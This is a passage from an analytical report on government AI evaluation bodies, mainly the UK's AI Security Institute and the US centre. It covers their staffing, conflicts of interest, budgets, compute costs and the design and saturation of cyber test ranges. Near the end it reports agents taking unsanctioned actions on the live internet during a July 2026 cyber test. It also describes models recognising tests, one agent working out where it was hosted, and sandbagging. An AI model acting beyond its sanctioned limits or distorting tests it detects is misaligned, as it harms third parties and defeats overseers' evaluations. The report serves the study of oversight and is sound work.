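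Headcounts are a poor basis for comparing these bodies with the evaluation teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because company evaluators who get stuck can ask the engineers who trained the model, an option public evaluators often lack.

Public bodies can also borrow people. By February 2024 AISI was working with over 20 outside organisations, including specialist companies that helped build its tests. US law lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits, which can share the cost. Borrowing is faster than hiring, but borrowed experts take most of the skill with them when they leave.

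### Why people accept less money

AISI can offer researchers some things that other employers can't, whatever they pay. It advertises access to several companies' models before release, freedom to publish and no commercial pressure. A company evaluator may see one unreleased model in great depth, but is unlikely to see a competitor's. AISI staff also have unusually direct access to decision-makers. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving describes helping with the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies, within days of starting work.

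Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, so moving to AISI was expensive. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving argued that coordination on AI was important and under-resourced, and expected to give up technical safety research to advise on policy. In a later post, Irving called this expectation "a bad take" because there was much more useful research to do outside the companies than it had seemed from inside one. Irving was also trying to recruit a successor in that later post, so it is partly an advert, but the admission makes it more convincing than most adverts.

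Other recruits described the job to the New York Times as a government "tour of duty". People accept a temporary pay cut more easily than a permanent one, particularly if experience in government makes them more employable afterwards. But AISI then has to keep replacing people. Its advert for a director asks for at least three years in post, but this is not binding.

Short spells of public service attract interest outside Britain too. The US Tech Force, a federal programme of one- and two-year technical jobs, drew over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month for cohorts of 1,000, according to the America First Policy Institute. Expressing interest is much easier than passing a technical interview, and most Tech Force jobs have nothing to do with evaluating frontier models. Still, the response is some evidence that a government salary does not deter everyone with technical skills.

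### Departures and changes of leadership

AISI has recently lost many of its senior people. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, took a promotion in the science department. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, of the intelligence agency GCHQ, would replace him temporarily. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. Irving left that year to move back to California for family reasons. Jade Leung then stepped back as chief technology officer at the end of September because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

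None of them publicly gave pay as the reason, though people rarely do, and none announced a move to a frontier company. Irving moved to a new non-profit that will research alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. The announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, says other researchers from AISI's alignment team are joining and the group wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. AISI therefore has to compete with non-profits that offer a similar mission outside the civil service.

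These departures seem to have done limited damage so far. AISI published results on GPT-6 Astra in September, while the changes were under way. Some of the people who left kept a role, with Leung becoming vice-chair and Irving continuing as an adviser. AISI has about 200 staff, so it can keep testing while it looks for a new chief scientist, which would be harder for a body a quarter of its size.

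CAISI's leadership changed more abruptly. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman then became acting head while also directing NIST, CAISI's parent organisation (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

The White House had become involved well before Fall resigned. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says that around April the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to work under those two. Losing three senior people could matter more to such a small centre than losing a director.

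In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing results. Nobody may have had clear authority to approve them, or the White House may have preferred to keep them private. The timing is consistent with both explanations. Critics told the Associated Press that political control could lead the centre to soften findings that the industry disliked. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has also called for it to get more support, so not every company in the industry wants a weak evaluator.

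The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to establish the centre in law, partly to protect its mission when administrations change. But all of the upheaval in 2026 happened under one president, so the law would also have to specify who can remove the director and who decides what the centre publishes.

AISI's position inside government has been different, though its formal freedoms are easy to exaggerate. Its forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), called itself a start-up inside government, and its chair reported to both the prime minister and the science secretary. The taskforce followed the same Treasury spending controls and conflict-of-interest policy as the rest of its department, but the prime minister wanted it to succeed and would help when a rule got in the way. Irving found that the friction decreased over time because good results persuaded officials to give AISI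 more freedom.

The AI Office could not easily copy this. It has over 100 legal responsibilities, so it needs lawyers and administrators as well as researchers, and it had to hire many of them before it could enforce anything. In autumn 2025 its safety unit still had no head. By then the office had recruited some strong technical staff, including people from Google and AISI, but at least two employees had left for AISI. Without a senior scientist, good junior evaluators can run tests but may struggle to overrule a company that says its own tests were adequate.

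### Working for both sides

Most people who know how to evaluate a frontier model learnt to do so at AI companies or in the small group of organisations around them. In its first months, the taskforce measured its progress by its researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI. In June 2023 it had one researcher, with three years of experience. The total passed 50 years by September and reached 168 in January 2024, helped by recruits from DeepMind and Microsoft. A rule against hiring from industry would have excluded much of the expertise that makes AISI useful.

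The same people may have a financial interest in the companies they test. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the taskforce. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value was approaching $900 billion. Even a small stake held through that period could have earned an evaluator far more than a lifetime of civil service pay. Selling removes the conflict, but few people will give up a gain like that and also take a lower salary.

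American rules create the same difficulty. Experts joining the federal government usually have to sell most of their shares in private technology companies, and the America First Policy Institute lists this among the reasons they stay away. It proposes a reserve of specialists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. This might be reasonable for its suggested first use, helping the Pentagon adopt software, but it would work badly for evaluation because an engineer at one AI company could end up testing a competitor's unreleased model.

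Conflicts of interest over future jobs are harder to police than those over shares. A tester who hopes to work at a company next year has nothing to sell or declare, but still has a reason to avoid annoying that company. British rules require former officials to seek approval for some outside jobs, and the taskforce applied these rules to its own appointees. The rules can delay or restrict a move after someone leaves, but they cannot remove the incentive while that person is still in the post.

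Advisers can also have conflicts of interest. Matt Clifford was vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board in 2023 and also chaired ARIA, a government agency that funds research. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported in September that Clifford had left the ARIA post because of a role at Anthropic, and that the chair of a parliamentary committee still had questions about conflicts of interest. ARIA does not evaluate models, so the dispute was not about a test result. Experts are so scarce that a public body that excluded everyone with past or possible future ties to the companies would have hardly anyone left to hire. A public body can at least keep people from testing a company they recently worked for and have somebody without those ties check the conclusions.

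## Budgets and compute

An evaluation body has to pay for staff, contractors, offices, secure computers and a growing amount of AI computing. Staff are still the largest cost in the published estimates, but computing is likely to take a larger share as tests get longer. AISI can pay for all this much more easily than CAISSI.

### What each public body receives

| Body and source of money | Amount | Period | Purpose |
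| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, stated budget | £66 million (about $89 million) | Each financial year | All its work |
| AISI, 2025 Spending Review | £240 million | 2026–27 to 2029–30, so £60 million a year | All its work |
| AISI, total reported in May 2026 | £360 million | Not stated, probably 2023 to 2030 | All its work |
| AISI, added in October 2026 | £120 million | Not stated | Testing, research and technical standards |
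| CAISSI, appropriation from Congress | $10 million | Fiscal year 2026 | All its work |
| CAISSI, Technology Modernization Fund loan | $10 million | Fiscal years 2025 and 2026 together | Evaluation tools, testing, best practices and research |
| CAISSI, president's request | $27 million | Fiscal year 2027 | $11 million for existing work, $16 million for more testing and analysis |
| AI Office | Roughly $8–17 million in salaries (estimate) | Each year | All staff, most of whom are not evaluators |
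| Canada's institute | C$50 million | Five years | All its work |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) rows overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. The £66 million figure comes from AISI itself. The £240 million is in the UK government's list of research allocations, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan. According to Wired-Gov's *Spending Review 2025* (2025), that £2 billion covers the four years from 2026–27, so AISI's share averages £60 million a year.

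The Star's £360 million is probably a total for 2023 to 2030, though the article gave no period. Subtracting the £240 million leaves £120 million for AISI's first two and a half years, which is plausible for a body that started with £100 million. The article put the £360 million next to the American centre's $10 million for a single year, which makes AISI's budget look 48 times larger. The yearly ratio is about nine to one, or six to one if half of the American loan is included. ABC News puts it at eight to one.

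The period covered by the £120 million is also unclear. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) calls it "additional" without giving a period, but lists another amount as "£10 million per year", so the £120 million is probably a total for several years. If it covers the three years from April 2027, AISI will have roughly £100 million a year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts the new money at $161 million, over ten times what CAISI had from all sources in fiscal 2026.

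CAISI's $27 million is only a request. In November 2026, a month into the new fiscal year, ABC News still reported an allocation of $10 million a year.

The AI Office's costs are hard to separate from the rest of the European Commission's. The estimate in the table multiplies the office's 140 staff by the salary range in its job advertisements, and excludes computing, contractors and buildings. Salaries for the 71 people in its two main enforcement units would come to $4–9 million. Japan's and Singapore's institutes are also part of larger organisations, so it is hard to tell how much either spends on testing.

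### What a full American centre would cost

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has estimated the budget the American centre would need for the work that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives it. A limited centre, which could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year, and a full one would cost $84 million.

The institute estimates that one technical post costs about $350,000. It gets this figure by multiplying the top General Schedule salary of $195,200 by 1.8, NIST's approximate ratio of internal running costs to salaries. It then works out how many people each task needs. Developing evaluations and standards is the largest item, at $24.6 million. Running evaluations and monitoring the field costs $13.7 million, sharing findings and working with industry and other countries costs $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government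 costs $3.5 million.

These add up to $52 million. The institute then adds leadership and support staff, and 10% for other overheads. It sets contracts and grants at 10% of the resulting base, and computing at 8%.

Dividing the $84 million total by 1.18 gives a base of about $71 million. That implies only $5.7 million for computing and a staff of about 185. Leadership and support would take nearly $13 million, at least $4 million more than the institute's stated ratio of one support employee to every six to ten technical staff implies. The published parts therefore do not fully account for the total.

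Including all costs, the full centre would cost about $454,000 per employee. AISI's £66 million for about 200 staff comes to $443,000 each. This similarity suggests that the estimate is realistic, though the evidence is weakened because the institute used AISI's staffing as one of its guides. At $454,000 per employee, $10 million would pay for 22 people and $27 million for 59.

The least convincing assumption is that evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates. The institute expects the centre to build most of its tests early and then move the engineers to other work. AISI's narrow cyber suite and METR's task set both became too easy for the best models much sooner than this assumption allows. If new tests become outdated as quickly, the $24.6 million will be a permanent cost and the engineers will not be free to move.

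The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a more ambitious body with 80 to 150 technical staff, which would also give emergency advice to the president. It would cost $67–155 million a year to run, plus $155–275 million to set up. The federation wants Congress to authorise the body for five years, over which the setup cost would average $31–55 million a year.

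The setup cost is the main difference between the two proposals. The federation wants a computing facility that could withstand attacks by hostile states, because some evaluations require the model's weights, which would be valuable to a thief, and others involve secrets such as nuclear weapons designs. The facility would need only 128 to 512 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models. Even at an assumed $50,000 each, 512 GPUs would cost about $26 million, so most of the setup money must be for other things, presumably mainly the secure building.

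FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports a third estimate, from Representative Jay Obernolte, who thinks the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year. The three figures are similar, but all come from people who want a larger centre, and Obernolte sponsors the bill that would establish it in law. Even these supporters are asking for about what AISI already has or is about to get.

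### Why testing uses so much computing

Until recently an evaluator could test a model cheaply by asking it a few thousand questions and marking the answers. Testing an agent costs more because the agent rereads the record of its work before each new action, so in a long run it reads the same text many times. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million when tested on the firm's index. The average task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54.

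Harder tasks need longer runs. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs scales with the time the task would take a person, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A one-minute task uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task uses millions, and a week of work uses billions. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour cyber range, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

Testing takes more compute as models become able to complete longer tasks. If the length of task they can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows nearly sixfold in a year, and the number of tokens needed to test at that length grows by a factor of 3.5 to 6. Newer models partly offset this increase by using fewer tokens on many of the tasks they can already do.

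Scores also rise with the token limit, but each gain takes more tokens than the last. In work with Irregular, the AI Security Institute found that each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate on cyber tasks. As an illustration, it described a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. The first doubling uses 2 million extra tokens per attempt, while going from 25 to 50 million uses 25 million extra for the same gain. Evaluators can't simply skip the higher limits, since around 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 to 50 million.

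Repeated attempts multiply the resources an evaluation needs. If a model's true success rate on a task is 50%, the standard error after 10 attempts is about 16 percentage points, and halving it takes 40 attempts. AISI usually makes five attempts per task. It acknowledges that its samples show the effect of larger budgets but are too small to measure success rates precisely.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* shows, across seven benchmarks, that raising the token limit improves scores much more in some fields than in others. On 71 cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 to 10 million tokens added almost 12 percentage points on average. But on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, nearly doubling the limit to 30 million added only 0.3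 points, and medical conversations gained about as little from a limit hundreds of times higher. A public body can save a lot of money by finding out where scores level off in each field, but it has to pay for some long runs first, and for more when a new model behaves differently.

### One suite at list prices

Five attempts at each task in AISI's 71-task cyber suite make 355 runs of up to 50 million tokens each, so the suite's cost is easy to estimate at current prices.

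*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists both models at $8 per million tokens of new input and $40 per million tokens of output, 20% less than the previous versions. Input that the model has already read can be much cheaper because Anthropic caches it. *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists cached input at $0.20 per million tokens.

Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a full-length run are output, as in Artificial Analysis' test, and 5% are new input.

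| Part of a 50-million-token run | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 0.5 million | $40 | $20.00 |
| New input | 2.5 million | $8 | $20.00 |
| Cached input | 47 million | $0.20 | $9.40 |
| Total | 50 million | | $49.40 |

If every run used its full allowance, the suite would cost about $17,500 per model. The real bill would be lower because many runs finish early. AISI's runs at this limit, on older models, cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The estimate excludes the charge for writing text to the cache, which would raise it somewhat. Without a cache, a run that used its full allowance would cost $416 and the suite almost $148,000. Engineers who set up caching badly could therefore waste more than a third of a staff member's yearly cost on one model.

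The Last Ones is even cheaper to run. Ten attempts at 100 million tokens each would cost about $1,000. AISI's internationally cited result on Mythos Preview therefore needed very little compute compared with the labour of building the range. With the $350,000 that one technical post costs, a public body could run the whole cyber suite on 20 models.

Longer tasks cost more. AISI's "billions of tokens" for a week's work could mean 2 billion per attempt, which would cost about $2,000 at the same mix of tokens. A suite of 30 such tasks with five attempts at each would cost nearly $300,000 per model. By December 2025 AISI had tested over 30 frontier systems in about two years, so 15 a year is a reasonable workload. At that rate, one suite in one field would cost $4.4 million a year, over three quarters of the computing budget in the Institute for Progress' full centre.

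Time is also a constraint. Claude Fable 5.2 generates about 103 tokens a second, so the 20 million output tokens in a week-long task would take 54 hours. Anthropic sells a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price. A body with only a few days to test a model before release might have to pay for the fast mode.

### If computing takes a larger share

Four suites of week-long tasks would cost about $18 million a year, or 25% of the institute's base instead of 8%. Four is a somewhat high estimate, because not every field would need such long runs. The total would rise by only about 14%, because the institute's other costs stay the same. The total is B × (1.10 + c), where B is the base and c is computing's share of it.

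| Computing as a share of the base | Full centre: computing | Full centre: total | Limited centre: total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% (published estimate) | $5.7 million | $84 million | $26 million |
| 25% | $18 million | $96 million | $30 million |
| 50% | $36 million | $114 million | $35 million |
| 100% | $71 million | $149 million | $46 million |

Tripling the computing share raises the cost of the full centre by only 14%, so the estimate is reasonably safe for about a year even if 8% is much too low. It becomes unreliable if computing needs grow quickly. If computing started at 25% of the base and the tokens needed rose 3.5 times in a year at constant prices, computing would reach almost 90% of the base by the following year. Prices have been falling, but one 20% cut is small compared with growth of that size.

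A centre with a fixed budget would have to give up staff instead. With $27 million, CAISSI could employ 59 people with computing at 8%, but only 44 at 50%. It could also set lower token limits, which is cheaper and harder for outsiders to notice, but its results would understate what the models can do.

### Who pays for it

AISI has priority access to public computing through the UK's AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for AI research, and the government's programme to build faster machines. This computing is worth over £1.5 billion in total. AISI gets only a share of its use, but that share could still be large for a body with a £66 million budget. The 2025 Spending Review funded a twentyfold expansion of the research resource and set aside up to £750 million for a new supercomputer.

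Access to a public supercomputer helps AISI with only some kinds of testing. The machine can run open-weight models, such as those from DeepSeek, and is well suited to AISI's own research. To run a closed model there, AISI would need the model's weights, which developers are reluctant to hand over, so it normally has to send its questions to the developer's computers. The developer then supplies the computing, even when the government pays for it.

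AISI's account of its work with Irregular gives the cost per run but not who paid. An unreleased model may have no list price, and the developer probably provides the tokens free as part of the agreement. This saves public money but gives the developer influence over the test, because rationing tokens can make its model look weaker than it is.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic promised the British government up to £200 million in credits for using their models. At face value, that equals three years of AISI's budget. HM Treasury says the credits are for a new AI Biosecurity Lab that will detect and track biological threats, so they should not be counted as evaluation funding. They also presumably cost the companies less than £200 million, since list prices normally include a profit.

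The companies' cash contributions are much smaller and pay for outside alignment research, through the Alignment Project that AISI runs. Greenberg's *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project* lists Anthropic and Amazon among the project's partners. OpenAI later added £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which puts the fund at over £27 million. So OpenAI has provided about a fifth of the money for a programme run by a body that tests its models. I would worry about this more if the money paid for the tests.

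Congress is the most obvious source of money in the United States, but the Institute for Progress points out that the Commerce Department could act without it. NIST's laboratory account is about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of which is flexible. Raising the centre's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of the flexible part, which NIST's other laboratories would surely resist. Other agencies could also buy evaluations from the centre, though the institute doubts that this would pay for even the limited version. The institute also supports a bill to create a NIST foundation that could take money from industry and charities, which would raise the same concern as OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project.

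### What the companies spend

Frontier companies publish little about what they spend on evaluation, and the most useful recent figure covers research as a whole. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 230 working days that is $552,000 a year, more than the Institute for Progress allows for the entire cost of a technical post.

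The institute's $5.7 million for computing comes to about $134 per employee per working day, roughly one eighteenth of the OpenAI figure. If each of AISI's 100 or so technical staff used AI at OpenAI's rate, the bill would be $55 million a year, over 60% of AISI's current budget.

This comparison overstates the gap in one respect. OpenAI's researchers mostly use AI to help write code and run experiments, while the evaluation costs above are for testing AI. A public body needs AI for both purposes, but its evaluators may not need as much help from it as people training new models do. OpenAI also runs its own models and doesn't pay list prices, so its real cost is lower than $2,400.

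Hardware figures have a similar problem. The Federation of American Scientists compares its proposed cluster of up to 512 GPUs with the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B and the 200,000 in xAI's Colossus. The companies' GPUs are mostly for training, which takes far more computing than running a finished model, so a public evaluator doesn't need nearly as many.

| Figure | What it covers |
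| --- | --- |
| OpenAI: $2,400 of AI a day for the median researcher | All research |
| Meta and xAI: 16,000 and 200,000 GPUs | Mainly training |
| AISI: £66 million a year | All its work, including research and policy advice |
| Institute for Progress: $5.7 million a year for computing | All the full centre's work, mainly evaluation |
| AISI: about $10 per cyber run | Evaluation only |
| Artificial Analysis: $26.54 per task | Evaluation only |

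None of the company figures in the table lists evaluation separately, so they do not show how many times more a company spends on testing than a public body does. Even with equal budgets, the company could run more tests because it pays only the cost of running its own models.

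## Building tests that stay useful

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, costs about $1,000 per model to run. Security engineers spend months building a test like this, and it can become too easy for a new generation of models soon after it is finished. How long a test stays useful therefore matters more to a public body than the price of running it.

### From a threat to a working test

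Evaluators start with a threat model, which describes who might misuse an AI system, what they would attempt and where they would need help. They use it to decide which tasks are worth building. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that AISI commissioned its own capture-the-flag tasks before adapting public ones because it knew better than the organisers of hacking competitions which risks it wanted to measure. Players also post solutions to public tasks online, so a model may have seen the answers in training.

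Public tasks come with a free human baseline, because hundreds of people may have tried them. For a private test, the evaluators have to find experts and pay them. AISI did this for two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. PhD holders scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Without these baselines, nobody could tell that a model scoring 45% on both sets had beaten the experts in biology but fallen slightly short of them in chemistry.

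Most capture-the-flag tasks use a few Linux servers that can all connect to each other, while a real company's network has Windows machines, internal barriers, monitoring and plenty of dead ends. AISI looked for existing cyber ranges with these features but found few that suited its needs. Most are designed to train human students and steer them towards one particular weakness. Ghanem suspected that good ranges are rare because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks, and thought that was probably the right use of their time.

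Even AISI, the public body with the largest technical team, bought some of this skill from outside to build its best-known test. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page from the American security company SpecterOps, quotes AISI thanking the firm for designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks.

On hacking tasks, AISI can count flags and completed steps, and software can summarise where each attempt got stuck. Written work is harder to mark. For laboratory protocols, AISI uses AI graders that give a score from 1 to 10, where anything below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential. It then tried some of the protocols in a real laboratory to check that the scores were valid.

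Elicitation can change a result as much as the choice of tasks can. In late 2024, average success on a standard programming benchmark was almost 40% higher with the best outside scaffolds than with the best model in a minimal scaffold. AISI's staff also give a model hints on tasks it cannot solve alone. If one small hint is enough, a slightly better model will probably solve the task without help, so a body can use these sessions to see when it will need a harder test.

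### Inspect

AISI reuses software across evaluations. In April 2024 it released Inspect, a free framework for testing language models. The tester supplies the tasks, the tools the model may use and a scoring rule, and Inspect runs the tests and records the results. It can also use a second model as the grader. In November 2024 AISI added a public collection of dozens of ready-made tests. It has since released tools for isolating agents, reading their transcripts and stopping repeated runs once an estimate is precise enough.

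This arrangement lets evaluators replace the tasks without replacing everything around them. It also helps smaller institutes, which can start from working software instead of spending their first year writing it.

Inspect helps less with the most laborious tests. According to Ghanem, its standard set-ups in February 2025 were simple networks of containers (lightweight, isolated environments for running software), which did not work well for Windows or realistic monitoring. AISI instead ran its ranges as virtual machines on its own powerful servers, which gave it much more control but also much more to build and maintain.

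### What happened to the network test

The Last Ones is a test with 32 steps across about 20 machines. The leading models soon got much further through it with the same limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Results published | Model | Average progress | Full completions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 steps | None |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 steps | 3 of 10 |
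| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Step 11 | – |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Step 17 | 1 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Most capable US models | Step 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

The July figures come from AISI's joint assessment with CAISSI, published under that centre's earlier name, CAISI (2026). By then, about three months after the first model completed the range, four publicly released closed models had done so. With ten attempts each, 6 and 7 completions are practically the same result, so the test could no longer rank the strongest models.

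Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 still scored far below the leading American models on The Last Ones, and their scores clearly differed from each other. A government can therefore keep using the test for some time to measure how far Chinese or open-weight models trail the frontier, even though it needs a harder range for the frontier itself.

When the first model completed the range in April, the AI Security Institute warned that test environments without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the most capable models. It does not appear to have published how long The Last Ones took to build, but the build time of a harder successor is known.

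AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes Zero Energy, the successor to The Last Ones, as AISI's hardest range to date. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route through the network. Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026) reports that experts took five months to build it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

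GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. As a pass-or-fail test, Zero Energy went from impossible to solved with no published result in between, so it could never rank several strong models. Five months is slightly longer than AISI's cyber time horizon takes to double, so the capabilities the range was built to test were growing from the start.

When every new model passes a test, evaluators can still compare how much time and money each one needs. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Some of that difference may come from OpenAI's prices and server speed, so time and cost are weaker measures of skill than success rate.

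AISI can also make Zero Energy harder without building a new range. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to alarms, and AISI turned off some Windows security features that did not work well in a simulation. An error in the network's set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These weaknesses are a reason not to conclude that either model could break into a well-defended company. They also show that a finished range needs continual checking, and updates to keep its software in line with what real companies use.

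### Can a suite last for many years?

The Institute for Progress assumes in its budget that evaluation suites "can run for many years before needing major updates". The record of hacking tests is strong evidence against this. Models went from solving none of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks to solving most of them in about a year. The Last Ones could no longer rank the leading models about three months after a model first completed it, and Zero Energy could barely rank them in the first place.

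Other tests have stayed useful longer. AISI's figures imply that the best score on its biology questions was around 61% in late 2025, nearly two years after models passed the PhD baseline, so the questions could still distinguish a good model from a better one. On AISI's tests of the skills needed for self-replication, success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. A suite in these fields might last two or three years, which is longer than the cyber tests lasted but less than "many years".

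The assumption works best for tests of what a model tends to do. For example, the institute wants the American centre to check foreign models for Chinese state propaganda, and a more capable model does not automatically repeat less of it. Such a test could stay useful for a long time if developers never see the questions. Software also lasts, as Inspect has, so a centre might reasonably plan to build its tools once but write new hacking tasks every year.

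Keeping an easy test for too long wastes effort and can also hide differences between models. Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the newer Mythos Preview were close to saturated. The two models therefore looked similar on them, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Officials who relied on those benchmarks would have underestimated Mythos Preview without any sign that their tests had failed.

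### Trials with people

Once an automated test exists, evaluators can run it on a new model within days. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release. But an automated test measures only what the model does by itself. If evaluators worry that a model could help someone with little training do something dangerous in a laboratory, the most direct test is to give some people the model and see whether they do better than others without it.

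A laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices takes months, because the organisers have to recruit people, prepare a safe laboratory and wait while the participants work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices, in which help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the models tested were no longer the best available. Claude Opus 4.5 had come out in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the results.

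A trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, so "no significant difference" does not mean no effect. The finding also cannot be assumed to apply to models released since the trial.

A faster study gave a very different impression. AISI asked non-experts to write protocols for recovering a virus, and those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those who had only the internet. The increase in probability is smaller than the increase in odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. The effect was still large, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9 for the odds ratio.

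Both findings can be right, because writing down a procedure and carrying it out are different skills. Handling cells or measuring tiny volumes takes practice that a chatbot cannot supply. The slow trial is valuable even though it arrived late, because it suggests that good scores on written biology tests may overstate how much a model helps in practice. A public body can't wait for a laboratory trial before every release, but it could run one every year or two to learn how far to trust its quick tests.

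### The July 2026 incident

A hacking test has to give an agent room to act without letting it affect anyone outside the test. AISI failed to do this in July 2026, when agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber challenge, which it ran across several models. Its security team discovered the problem on 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff contained it within about an hour and their investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

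The hour is counted from when AISI discovered the activity, which had begun three days earlier. AISI noticed it through its general security monitoring because it had no system for watching that evaluation as it ran. It had allowed internet access so the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admitted that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough. The safety arrangements had gone out of date much as a set of tasks does, but with more serious consequences.

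AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several AISI teams worked on the repairs with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-security agency. The pause lasted about two months, during which the time horizon would lengthen by roughly a third at the growth rate AISI estimated in February.

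The changes will also cost money every year. AISI now has tighter controls on internet access, monitors evaluations as they run and checks each task's design more closely. It added the design checks partly because errors in the instructions had made the challenge look impossible in some runs, which may have encouraged agents to go beyond the task. The Institute for Progress's published breakdown for an American centre has no separate item for this kind of work. The secure facility that the Federation of American Scientists proposes is mainly meant to prevent theft, and containing agents is a different problem that needs its own engineers. CAISSI may not have several teams to divert to this work for two months.

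AISI used settings that were common among frontier evaluators, and OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported incidents of their own. The episode is better evidence that agents have become too capable for the usual precautions than that public testers are careless.

### Models that recognise a test

After the incident, AISI could not be certain whether the agents had thought any of it was real, and its early analysis found mixed evidence. If an agent believed it was in a fictional scenario, its actions are weaker evidence of what it would do in ordinary use.

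Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The clues can be small, such as an invented company with no old emails or a task that is too neat. In an experiment AISI reported in April 2026, the institute placed an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its research platform and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who a human operator was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity.

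A model that recognizes a test can distort the result in either direction. It may behave better than usual because its behavior might be checked, as some cars emitted less when they detected an emissions test, or worse because nothing seems to be at stake. It may also hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. By December 2025, AISI had found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

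Tests of ability are less affected than tests of behaviour when a model recognises that it is being tested. On Zero Energy, AISI tested whether models could reach a set goal. A model that guessed the network was artificial could still show its full skill, and reaching the goal proved it had that skill. A model's refusal to deceive anyone during a test is much weaker evidence, because the model might act differently with a real user.

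Companies have the same problem with their own behaviour tests. Running more tests does not solve it, because a model that detects it is being watched may behave differently when it is not. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but realism is expensive and can be dangerous. AISI had given its agents internet access in July to make its tests more realistic.

### What governments can add

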